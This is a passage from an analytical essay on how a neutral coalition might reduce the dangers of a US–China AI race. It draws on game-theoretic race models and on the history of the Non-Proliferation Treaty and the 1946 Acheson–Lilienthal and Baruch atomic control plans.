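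Secrecy sped up the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, so the United States rushed to build its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviets had 4. The public launch of Sputnik in 1957 also sped up the Americans, but by revealing that the race was close. A coalition with its own experts might consider publishing estimates of how far each superpower had got. If these findings hold, that would slow a race in its early, uncertain years but could speed it up near the end.

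A coalition that builds its own AI models could also weaken precautions against a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a version of their model in which the losing state's carelessness can contribute to a disaster too, as it would if both states ran dangerous tests during the race. Both then take fewer precautions, since each bears the burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit. The model has only two states, but the same reasoning would seem to apply when a coalition starts running dangerous tests of its own.

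*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* allows a rough comparison of these effects. Three racing laboratories face a 75% risk of catastrophe, a figure taken from a worked scenario rather than estimated from data. The risk is 53% with two laboratories, and 49% with three if the prize depends only half as strongly on who arrives first. Halving the prize's share of what the laboratories stand to gain has the same effect in the equations. So if a coalition joined two racers as a third and halved the value of arriving first, the risk would fall only from 53% to 49%. The risk falls much further, to about 6%, if every racer publishes its findings immediately so that nobody can get ahead, but a third party cannot bring that about by sharing only its own work.

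### Laggards that gamble

In the models so far, the racers have been equals or have known little about who was ahead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies a race between two states that know which of them is ahead. Both gradually learn about a technology that can harm them both. In each period, a state can wait or deploy any version that its knowledge allows. A more powerful version gives the state a better chance of victory, but it also raises the risk of a disaster. A state that waits long enough masters the technology and can use it safely, but its rival may get there first.

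A laggard that is hopelessly behind gives up and does little harm. One that is not very hostile waits until it has caught up. The danger comes from a hostile laggard whose weapon is already good enough to give it a real chance. It deploys the weapon before understanding it, and the leader may then hurry too. The paper compares this to runners who are somewhat behind near the end of a race and can win only by cutting a corner. When such a laggard catches up, the risk to everyone falls, because it can get the same performance from a version of the weapon it understands better.

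The laggard gambles if enmity multiplied by the performance of its less advanced version is above a threshold. A coalition could easily push these two numbers in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented figures, that the threshold is 0.26, enmity is 0.8 and performance is 0.3. The product is 0.24, so the laggard waits. A coalition then offers protection that lowers enmity to 0.7 and technology that raises performance to 0.4. The product rises to 0.28, so the laggard gambles. If the coalition had offered only protection, the product would have fallen to 0.21.

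This gives a coalition reason to prefer help that makes a laggard safer without improving its weapons. If the coalition does share powerful technology, sharing enough to let the laggard catch up fully may be safer than sharing half as much. Stafford and colleagues consider whether middle powers should help the laggard catch up or help the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard stops trying. They are wary of both, and suggest that reducing enmity through institutions that build trust may work better. In their model, lowering enmity is one of the few changes that never increase the risk.

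Safety research doesn't always reduce the overall risk of disaster, because people who feel safer sometimes take more risks, an effect called risk compensation. Stafford and colleagues work through a case with fairly low enmity, at 0.3. Neither state deploys the most powerful version of the technology it can build if each attempt carries a disaster risk above about 20%. Between 17% and 20%, a state does so only if the two are level. Below 17%, both do so at every stage. Research that cut the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would start deploying their most powerful versions.

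This problem matters for a coalition that shares its safety research, and it is worst between states that are not very hostile, because they were holding back and safer technology gives them less reason to. Bitter rivals deploy their most powerful versions anyway, so making those versions safer is a clear gain. A coalition that had succeeded in calming the race would therefore do better to wait for large safety improvements than to release small ones. The effect is milder in the *Prizes* model. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 66%. It would fall to 63% if the laboratories did not respond by racing faster.

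Conditions on the help might limit the damage. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return for others. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models developers who can either punish rivals that ignore safety or reward those that respect it, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff. Punishment can make development safer but can also hold back innovation too much. Rewards avoid that, and in several of the simulations they keep development safe while making it faster. That helps if the coalition's aim is to avoid disasters, but rewards may work against a coalition that wants to slow the race itself, perhaps to give governments time to adapt.

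*Safety Not Guaranteed* assumes in all its findings that a disaster is worse for each state than losing. It also considers only the least dangerous equilibrium when there are several, so rivals that fail to coordinate could do worse than the findings suggest.

### When shared danger restrains the racers

A catastrophe from AI would probably hit the loser of a race as well as the winner. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this shared danger, however large, would not by itself stop a race already under way. In the model, each of two states decides whether to deploy its AI first. If the AI goes wrong, both suffer the same loss, D, whichever of them deployed it. Because D is part of the payoff from both leading and following, it cancels out when a state compares the two.

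Three terms remain: the cost of deploying, I, the chance that the AI works, π, and the follower's share of its value, S. A state gains by deploying first once the AI is worth more than I/((1 − 2S)π). With a cost of 10 and an even chance of success, that threshold is 20 if the follower gets nothing and 40 if the follower gets a quarter of the value. If the two split the value equally, a state never gains by deploying first. In this formula, the follower's share comes out of the leader's. If a coalition provided the follower's quarter without reducing the leader's prize, the threshold would rise from 20 to only about 27.

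Tan's "suicide region" is the range of values at which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Suppose a disaster means a loss of 100. If the follower gets nothing, deploying is worth its risks only above 120, so the region runs from 20 to 120. Giving the follower a quarter moves the region to between 40 and 160, which delays the danger without removing it. The region disappears only when the follower gets about 45%, which few leaders would accept. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) extends Tan's thresholds to more racers and has pairs of them agree to pool computing power and share the results, with no third party to enforce the terms.

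Tan's argument depends on the assumption that a state cannot make itself safer by waiting, because its rival will deploy an equally dangerous AI instead. If one state's restraint leads the other to hold back too, waiting does reduce the danger. *The Manhattan Trap* starts from this possibility. It argues that if superintelligence gave its first owner a decisive military advantage, a race for it could lead to war, loss of control over the AI, or a concentration of power at home that the winner's democracy might not survive. A state that understood these risks would prefer that nobody raced.

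Such a situation is a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back if its rival does and to race if its rival races. The paper gives an example in which both states get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the state it leaves behind gets 0. (The printed table swaps the last two numbers, but the text makes the intended order clear.) In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing even when it is sure that its rival will not.

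With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees even a 12% chance that its rival will too, so a coalition would have little to add. But the numbers are meant only to show the structure, and a frightened government might judge the payoffs differently. Suppose both states get 3 from holding back and 1 from racing, while a lone racer gets 2.5 and the state left behind gets −3. A state then needs to be 89% sure that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. If a coalition raises the payoff of the state left behind from −3 to 0, it needs to be only 67% sure. If that payoff rises above 1, it needs no trust at all, because holding back is better whatever the rival does. *The Manhattan Trap* describes a strong commitment device in the same way, as one that makes cooperation the best choice even when the other side defects. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, the coalition can achieve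 this without changing the lone racer's payoff.

The same paper gives an example of how a state might race despite the danger. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. Because the United States considers a Chinese superintelligence no better than extinction, it builds. If a coalition made a Chinese lead less than half as bad as extinction, the expected harm from holding back would be less than that of a 10% chance of extinction, and the United States would do better to wait. The example leaves out whatever the United States would gain from having the technology, so the coalition would need to reduce the harm somewhat further.

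*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe has to be before a state prefers a moratorium. In the model, a state either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, a figure based on surveys of experts. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, so the winner takes everything if the advantage is 1.

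Their formulas show what a coalition could change. When two evenly matched states are fairly sure superintelligence is possible and the winner takes everything, a state pauses alongside a pausing rival only if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. To pause while its rival races, it must put that figure at 8.9 or more. If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, the two thresholds drop to 0.8 and 5.9. States that put the figure at 1.2 would then move from a certain race to a trust dilemma, while those that put it at 7 would move from a trust dilemma to pausing whatever their rival does. States that put it at 3 would stay in a trust dilemma, but each would need less confidence in its rival to pause.

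Roussel and colleagues also describe a situation in which the leading state pauses but the one behind races. One state has a moderate lead, the winner takes everything, and both states think a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good. The leader pauses whatever happens, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard races, and would pause only if it thought a catastrophe would be at least about 3.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.6 lowers that threshold to 1.7, which is below the states' estimate of two, so both pause.

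This is perhaps the best case for a coalition in any of these models, but it depends on the model's assumptions. Each state chooses only once and the race ends with the first superintelligence, so a laggard cannot pause now and race later. The winner's advantage is also the same whichever state wins. In practice, a coalition might protect the leader's friends but exclude the laggard, which is the only state whose choice needed to change.

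## Technology in return for restraint: the Non-Proliferation Treaty and AI

A leader can offer laggards technology in return for staying out of a race, instead of protecting whoever loses it. Governments have tried this with nuclear energy through the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to get them, and the nuclear powers promised to help with civilian uses such as power stations. Scholars still disagree about whether that help kept states away from the bomb or brought them closer to it.

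### The nuclear bargain

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 nations might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them at the time, and nine have them now. Dozens more have the money and skill to build them, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* (2021), a review by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank.

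The United States and the Soviet Union began working together on the treaty after China's first nuclear test surprised them both in 1964. By the end of 1966 they had agreed to forbid the transfer of weapons technology to states that lacked it. Many other governments objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots, according to Stafford and Trager, who use this history to think about AI. Some of these governments could bargain because American intelligence had judged in 1958 that they could build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers began revising the draft in the second half of 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved the result in June 1968.

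Under Article III, members without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which must not hamper their economic or technological development. Under Article IV, all members agree to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. Some governments also wanted the nuclear powers to disarm in return. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT*, American and Soviet negotiators refused to make the promises of the nuclear powers and the other members depend on each other, and the treaty only calls on members to pursue negotiations on disarmament. States without the bomb therefore got a share of the technology's benefits but very little power over the weapons others kept. Dennis and colleagues note that this inequality has caused growing resentment.

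The historian Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was a trade. He argues that the United States did not consider itself committed to helping states that gave up the bomb, and that it was willing to help some that never signed. Stafford and Trager reply that whatever the United States intended, the promise of help was essential to winning over the states that had to give something up.

The bargain also did little to slow the main arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union kept adding warheads to their long-range missiles until the late 1980s. An AI version could fail in the same way if it kept other countries out of the race while the United States and China continued to compete.

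### Protection from an ally

Many states that went without the bomb had an ally that promised to defend them, with its own nuclear weapons if necessary. This "nuclear umbrella" made falling behind less dangerous for them much more directly than civilian help did, since a power station does not protect a country from a nuclear-armed neighbour. It resembles what a coalition might offer with AI, but it was never neutral because it came from one side in the Cold War.

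Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combined statistics on many countries with a study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They found that security guarantees significantly reduce the tendency to seek nuclear weapons. But Ladha (2017), in *In the Shadow of the Umbrella*, points out that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all had American guarantees during the Cold War and still took steps towards building a bomb.

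One explanation is that the protected state doubts its ally will fight. But according to *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire*, a state that fully believes its ally would use nuclear weapons may fear being dragged into a nuclear war, and may respond by keeping its distance or arming itself.

Both worries arise because someone else decides when to use the weapons. A government with its own copy of a defensive AI system would have less reason to worry about either, since it could run the system without asking anyone. But a copy offers weaker protection than an alliance, because no ally has promised to fight.

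### Whether civilian help spread the bomb

The case against nuclear sharing is that civilian aid can help a country build weapons. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a civilian reactor that Canada had supplied, according to a guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). The post also says Iraq probably meant to misuse a French-supplied reactor, which Israel bombed in 1981. North Korea and South Africa built bombs after their scientists had trained under civilian programmes, in the Soviet Union and the United States respectively.

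Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that states that received help were more likely both to start a weapons programme and to finish one, especially if they faced a security threat. Even seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists, raised the odds. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, likewise found that transfers of sensitive nuclear technology were an important cause of proliferation.

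In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) counted 28 countries that built, began building or inherited power reactors between 1945 and 2009 and never seriously pursued nuclear weapons. Of the 17 countries that pursued them after 1954, only five had started an energy programme first. Only one of those five, Argentina, already had a power reactor running when it began its pursuit, and scholars dispute whether Argentina wanted a bomb at all.

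Miller argues that a nuclear industry makes a bomb politically harder to build, even if it makes one technically easier. Visits by foreign suppliers and inspectors make a secret weapons programme easier to spot. In the 1970s the United States blocked or restricted planned exports of the most sensitive equipment to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. A country with nuclear power stations also has more to lose from sanctions. When Miller was writing, 31 countries ran nuclear power programmes, but only twelve made the fuel rods that the most common type of reactor needs.

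States that wanted to avoid this scrutiny often chose not to have a nuclear energy programme. Israel secretly built a reactor with French help, and Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed after 1981. American intelligence missed much of the Iraqi effort, partly because it expected Iraq to need a large foreign reactor first. A 1983 CIA report found "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" in Iraq.

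Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right, because they measure different things. Miller looks at power stations, which tie a state to a foreign fuel supplier for decades. Fuhrmann's agreements also include research reactors and training, which can teach a state a good deal without creating that tie. Timing also matters, because after India's test most major suppliers would help only states that joined nonproliferation agreements, as Gibbons (2019) notes in *Supply to Deny*. Case studies suggest that the offer of technology then persuaded some governments to join the NPT. Stafford and Trager point out that Fuhrmann's own results also link NPT membership to a lower chance of starting a weapons programme.

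For AI, this suggests that help is safest when the recipient keeps needing the supplier. That is a problem for a neutral coalition, whose members want a system that no supplier can cut off. A state that receives model weights and its own chips gains that independence, and the supplier loses the power to punish it for breaking its promises.

### Whether the treaty worked

More than 190 states have joined the NPT, and only North Korea has left, three years before its first nuclear test in 2006. No state has built a bomb while under the treaty and its inspections. But a state with no interest in nuclear weapons loses nothing by signing, so a low rate of proliferation among members is weak evidence by itself that the treaty restrains them.

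*CSIS's Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 statistical studies that tried to get around this problem. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link. The most careful, by Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu in 2016, compared members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join. It estimated the chance of a state pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year at 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it. At those rates, about half of the non-members would pursue a bomb within ten years, compared with 11% of the members.

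The gap is large, but governments hide their interest in nuclear weapons, so the comparison may have missed differences that mattered. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that any missed differences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. Small errors in dating secret programmes can also change the results, because there are few cases.

Even if the treaty restrained its members, the technology it offered may not have been the reason. Inspections are one possible explanation. They helped to expose cheating in Iran and North Korea, but they missed a great deal in Iraq. In 1991 coalition forces found a weapon design there and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. After that discovery, the IAEA began checking for hidden sites as well as declared ones. Another explanation, from the political scientists Andrew Coe and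 Jane Vaynman, is that the superpowers colluded to hold back their own allies. That cannot be the full explanation, because China, France, Argentina and Brazil all joined after the Cold War. But it suggests that an AI version of the treaty would work much better if Washington and Beijing both wanted it.

### A bargain enforced by the threat to race

*The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, bases a model of an AI race on the nuclear bargain. It is a July 2022 draft labelled "preliminary", and no journal version seems to have followed, so its results deserve some caution.

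In the model, two states each have a stock of AI knowledge, counted in discoveries. The leader starts G discoveries ahead. In each period a state can do research, which lowers its payoff by 1 and may produce a discovery. Research also causes occasional accidents that hurt both states. Any discovery at the frontier might be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. From then on, the winner gains τ in every period and the other state loses κ, which represents the harm from falling behind.

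Ordinary discoveries also have value. The leader gets the full value of a discovery that only it has, and each side gets half if both have it. Under the deal, the laggard does no research, and the leader gives it one older discovery each time the leader makes a new one. The leader keeps transformative AI for itself. For example, if the leader has 12 discoveries and the laggard has 10, the leader hands over the eleventh when it makes its thirteenth, and so stays two ahead.

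No court enforces the deal. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, both states race from then on, so each keeps its promise only while a race would leave it worse off.

In the paper's main example, τ is 1, κ is 4 and an ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period. A state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and one frontier discovery in ten is transformative. The outcome depends on the gap:

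- At a gap of 1, the laggard breaks the deal. It would win a race about 35% of the time, and the leader's old discoveries are not worth giving that up.
- At a gap of 2, both states keep the deal. The laggard's chance in a race is about 24%, low enough for it to prefer free technology and high enough to worry the leader.
- At a gap of 3 or more, the leader breaks the deal. The laggard would win at most 17% of the time, so the leader would sooner keep its discoveries and take the risk.

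Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect", because the gap has to be neither too small nor too large. The effect does not always occur. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being offered technology. If they are worth a lot, no deal works, whatever the size of the gap.

They see the same effect in the NPT. The nuclear powers made concessions because several states could soon have built a bomb, and most of the others were far enough behind to accept the deal. The history fits this account, although the superpowers could also use threats and alliances, which the model leaves out.

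The deal delays transformative AI only slightly. The leader goes on researching at full speed, so with these numbers the breakthrough takes 25 periods on average, compared with between 23 and 24 in a race starting from a gap of 2. The main safety gain is that only one state is causing accidents instead of two. Stafford and Trager suggest that weaker competition could also give the leader time to reflect before it deploys something risky, but in their model a state can only do research or not, so it cannot choose to research more carefully.

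### Why cash fails where knowledge works

Paying the laggard in money instead of technology has problems, although it looks simpler. If the leader pays all at once, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. If the leader pays in instalments, the laggard falls further behind with each new discovery the leader keeps to itself.

That slowly destroys the laggard's bargaining power. As the gap widens, a renewed race worries the leader less, so it is willing to give less in return for restraint. In some cases the laggard would eventually be too far behind to bother racing, and the leader could then stop giving anything. The laggard would foresee this and rejoin the race shortly before that point. The leader would foresee that too and stop giving slightly earlier still. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first, so the two states never make the deal.

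Sharing knowledge avoids this because the gap stays the same. A laggard that was two discoveries behind when it signed is still two behind ten years later, and it can threaten to race just as convincingly. Sharing has the greatest advantage over cash when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off. In other cases, both kinds of deal work or only cash does.

Stafford and Trager mention a third kind of payment, in which the leader lets the laggard use its AI online without revealing how it works. For enforcement, this looks much closer to cash. A country that has rented a model for five years may be no better at building one, so its threat to start racing is weaker than when it signed the deal.

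A sharing deal can also work under some secrecy. In one version of the model, the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research. For some parameter values, the laggard still has no reason to cheat, because research is expensive and an accident would reveal it. In another version, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands one over on a fixed schedule. That can also work, but bad luck may end the deal. If the leader makes no discoveries for a while and the laggard catches up, the leader has nothing left to hand over, and the laggard cannot tell whether the leader has run out or is cheating.

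### When high stakes make a deal easier

Stafford and Trager then reduce κ from 4 to 1 and leave everything else the same. Losing now does much less harm, and the laggard is willing to stay out of the race at any gap. But the leader refuses to share at any gap, so the two states race. The leader was sharing only because it feared coming second, and that outcome is no longer bad enough to justify giving up half the value of each discovery to avoid it.

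Solving the model's equations for other values of κ shows where each state would break the deal:

| Gap | Leader shares if κ is above | Laggard stays out if κ is below | κ = 4 | κ = 2 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.1 | Laggard races | Deal holds | Leader stops sharing |
| 2 | 3.0 | 5.8 | Deal holds | Leader stops sharing | Leader stops sharing |
| 3 | 5.1 | 12.4 | Leader stops sharing | Leader stops sharing | Leader stops sharing |

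A neutral coalition would try to lower κ. The table shows that this can help close rivals reach a deal, but can also break up a deal between states that are further apart. Suppose two states are two discoveries apart and have a working deal at κ = 4. If a coalition promises to protect whichever of them loses, and this halves κ to 2, the leader stops sharing and the race begins. If the states were only one discovery apart, the same promise would make a deal possible where there was none before. A deep enough cut in κ rules out a deal at any gap.

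The model assumes that losing would be equally bad for both states, but the harm could differ. The leader's κ determines whether it shares, and the laggard's determines whether it stays out. If a coalition protected only the laggard, reducing its κ to 2 while the leader's stayed at 4, the deal would hold at gaps of both 1 and 2. One-sided protection would therefore preserve the bargain better than neutral protection. But the leader would be much harder to persuade, because it might treat the coalition as its rival's ally.

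A coalition could also weaken the bargain by giving the laggard the same older technology that the leader was offering. The laggard would then have less reason to keep its promise. The coalition could avoid this by requiring the same restraint in return for its help.

These dangers matter only if a sharing deal exists or is likely. The United States and China have no such deal, so a coalition that lowers the stakes between them would not break one. The model also leaves out the main benefit that other race models predict from lower stakes, that states take more care as they race. If Washington and Beijing came close to a sharing deal, a coalition would then need to consider whether its protection would remove the leader's reason to sign.

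### Benefits without power

In a report published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, Dennis and colleagues divide what a leading state or company could share into three categories: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the profits. A laggard that accepted one of these in return for staying out of the race would want to know what it could still do if the sharing stopped.

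Resources include computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of how to train models. Countries could pool computing power much as European states pooled money for the physics laboratory CERN, or richer countries could pay for poorer ones to use cloud services. Of the three, resources do the most to keep a laggard able to race, so they come closest to the knowledge in Stafford and Trager's deal. But they work only in combination, since data and training methods are of little use without chips and people. Some are also easy to withdraw. Dennis and colleagues consider it an advantage that providers can adjust or cut off cloud computing, but a government that had given up its own AI programme in return for access would see this as the main risk.

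Access can mean ready-made applications, a paid connection to a company's model, or a model that anyone can download. It can be expensive for poor countries. In January 2025 ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month, so a year's subscription came to at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries. A leader would feel safest offering a connection that it can monitor and restrict, but that is the kind of access a recipient can least rely on.

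Profits are the most flexible of the three because money can buy almost anything, but governments have a poor record of giving money away. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income. Sharing profits also has the enforcement problem already described.

Dennis and colleagues are less hopeful than Stafford and Trager about sharing technology when the stakes are high. They expect sharing to be most contentious when AI matters most strategically, because leading states will want to keep their best technology. Both views can be right if the leader fears its rival enough to want a deal and can still find something safe to share. In Stafford and Trager's model it always can, because old discoveries never help the laggard catch up. Real AI systems are harder to sort into safe and unsafe, and an older one might still be good at finding security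 holes or designing weapons.

A leader can also use sharing to pressure other countries. Dennis and colleagues describe how a leader could restrict trade in a technology that would otherwise have spread, then offer to relax the restrictions in return for concessions. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) compare AI benefit sharing to foreign aid as a tool of rivalry between the United States and China, and worry that it will leave poorer countries having to choose between them. They suggest that countries with large markets, such as India, could demand better terms, including the means to develop frontier systems at home.

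A rival superpower is harder to satisfy than a poor country. Dennis and colleagues consider a future in which the United States is far ahead and offers its competitors limited benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests are safe. They expect this to be politically harder and riskier than sharing benefits with other countries.

Stafford and Trager's example shows why the deal might also fail to reassure a laggard. A laggard that keeps the deal still loses the race, and its payoff is then lower by κ, which is 4 in the example, in every later period. On average the leader hands over nine discoveries before the breakthrough, and these are worth about 4 per period to the laggard, so the gains roughly offset the loss. But few governments would weigh the two against each other as the model does if the gains were better medicine and faster growth and the loss was that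 another state could now disarm them.

The model also leaves out conflict and sabotage, which Stafford and Trager list as things to add later. A real laggard that expected to lose could attack the leader's data centres instead of accepting older technology. Many of the states that gave up nuclear weapons had an ally's bombs to protect them. Neither China nor the United States would have such a protector if the other took the lead. To feel safe, the loser would probably want something it could use without the winner's permission, such as a veto over the most dangerous uses of the winning system or a comparable system of its own.

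## Projects that include both rivals: the 1946 atomic plans and a joint US–China AI laboratory

In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, a group of American advisers designed a plan to give every major power a fallback that no rival could switch off. An international body would take over the dangerous atomic work and carry it out in several countries, so that if one country broke the rules, the others could respond from almost the same starting point. The United Nations debated a version of the plan for six months but never adopted it. The joint AI laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose would try to give the United States and China a similar fallback.

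### An owner for the dangerous work

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out the 1946 design. It became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the government committee that asked for it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the five-member panel of consultants that wrote it. The other members were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives. The State Department published the report in March 1946 as a basis for discussion, not as policy.

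The consultants first considered banning bombs but letting each country run its own nuclear plants under inspection, an idea they unanimously rejected. Making fuel for a power station and making material for a bomb involve many of the same steps, so inspectors would have to judge what a plant's operators intended. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Few good scientists would want such a job, and inspectors who did no research would soon know less than the people they were inspecting. A government that doubted its neighbour's promises would also have a reason to start its own secret programme.

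The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. Only the Authority could mine uranium and thorium, produce bomb material in quantity or do research on atomic explosives. Countries could still use radioactive materials in medicine and run small research reactors. Eventually they could also generate power with "denatured" fuel that the Authority had treated to make it hard to use in a bomb.

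This would make cheating easier to spot. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would break the rules, whatever its owner meant to do with the ore. The Authority's own geologists and engineers would see a good deal in their ordinary work. Because they would also be doing the most advanced research, they would be more likely to recognise a new way of making a bomb.

### Why a seizure would leave nobody far behind

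The Authority's plants would have to be in some country, and that country could seize them. The consultants admitted that any UN guard would be little more than a token against the host's army. They therefore wanted the Authority's charter to spread plants and stockpiles among nations in a "strategic balance". If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs, so the seizure "need not place them at a disadvantage" (*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*). The Authority would also keep its stocks of bomb material small and choose plant designs that were hard to misuse. The consultants thought a country would then need a year or more after a seizure to make enough bombs to affect a war.

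Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rivals each host a plant that could produce ten bombs a year after twelve months of conversion. One seizes its plant on 1 January, and the other notices at once but argues for a month before seizing its own on 1 February. The first country's lead is then one month of production, or less than one bomb. If the two had raced in secret and one had finished three years earlier, it could have had 30 bombs before its rival had any. The plan would therefore have made falling behind much less dangerous. A country's safety would have depended much more on how quickly it reacted to a seizure than on how well it had done in the race.

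The consultants wrote that other countries needed this because, with every plant in the United States, those countries could only trust American intentions or secretly build their own bombs.

The protection had limits. It covered the major powers, which would host plants, but a small state without one would have had to hope that a larger country reacted in time. The United States would also still have had the engineers who built the first bombs, so if every host had seized its plants on the same day, the Americans would probably have built a bomb first, at least in the early years.

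### The order in which America would give up its lead

Barnard and colleagues expected the American position to change profoundly within five to twenty years whatever happened, so sharing knowledge would only speed up the loss of the American lead. They planned to release the knowledge in stages. Other governments would first get enough theory to judge the plan. Once the Authority existed, it would receive most of the remaining science, then industrial methods when it was ready to build plants, and finally bomb designs. Acheson's committee estimated that the first stage might save a well-equipped rival up to a year on a five-year bomb programme.

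Physical assets would move more slowly. The Authority would start by surveying and taking control of the world's uranium, while American plants and bombs stayed where they were. The consultants set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. They wrote that if the plan collapsed partway through, the country would still be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

The 1946 plans left the timetable for moving to international control to later negotiations, because it would not affect how well the finished system worked. That was probably right, but the timetable determined which countries would be vulnerable during the transition. A country without the bomb would have to admit foreign geologists and give up its own programme, perhaps years before it hosted a plant comparable to those in the United States. During those years, being behind would harm it as much as ever,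 and it would have stopped trying to catch up.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, who had advised two earlier presidents, to present the American proposal. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman trusted him to defend American interests and would not give up the bomb without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build one. In his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the Authority, its monopoly on dangerous work and the spread of plants around the world.

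Baruch's main addition was a set of penalties, fixed by treaty, for offences such as having an illegal bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or obstructing its work. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto penalties, but Baruch wanted "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued there would be no time for debate, since a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended.

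Baruch's change also made the plan feel less safe to a country that expected to lose votes. In the consultants' design, a country's main protection was the plant on its own soil, which it could use without anyone's permission. Baruch let a majority punish a great power against its will, and the Soviet Union had few allies on the Commission.

Baruch also proposed that the United States stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after an adequate control system was in operation, with punishments for violations in place. The consultants had left this timing open.

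### The Soviet answer

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, according to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021), which gives a Russian view of the talks. This would have ended the American lead almost at once, before anyone could reliably check whether other countries were building bombs. In July Gromyko told a closed meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, should handle violations, as N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported.

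The Soviet position on inspection then softened. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, traces the change through documents from Stalin's files. On 12 October a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned Moscow that its position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Later that month the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, publicly attacked Baruch's plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly. But in November he proposed permanent international inspection within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved.

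Neither side gave way on the veto. In his final proposals of 5 December, Baruch still asked the great powers not to use it to shield violators, according to the text Gromyko (1946) sent to Moscow in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*. On 31 December the Commission approved its report, which included Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could go no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Token debate continued into 1948, according to OSTI's *international control*, part of a US Energy Department history. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

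### Why the plan failed

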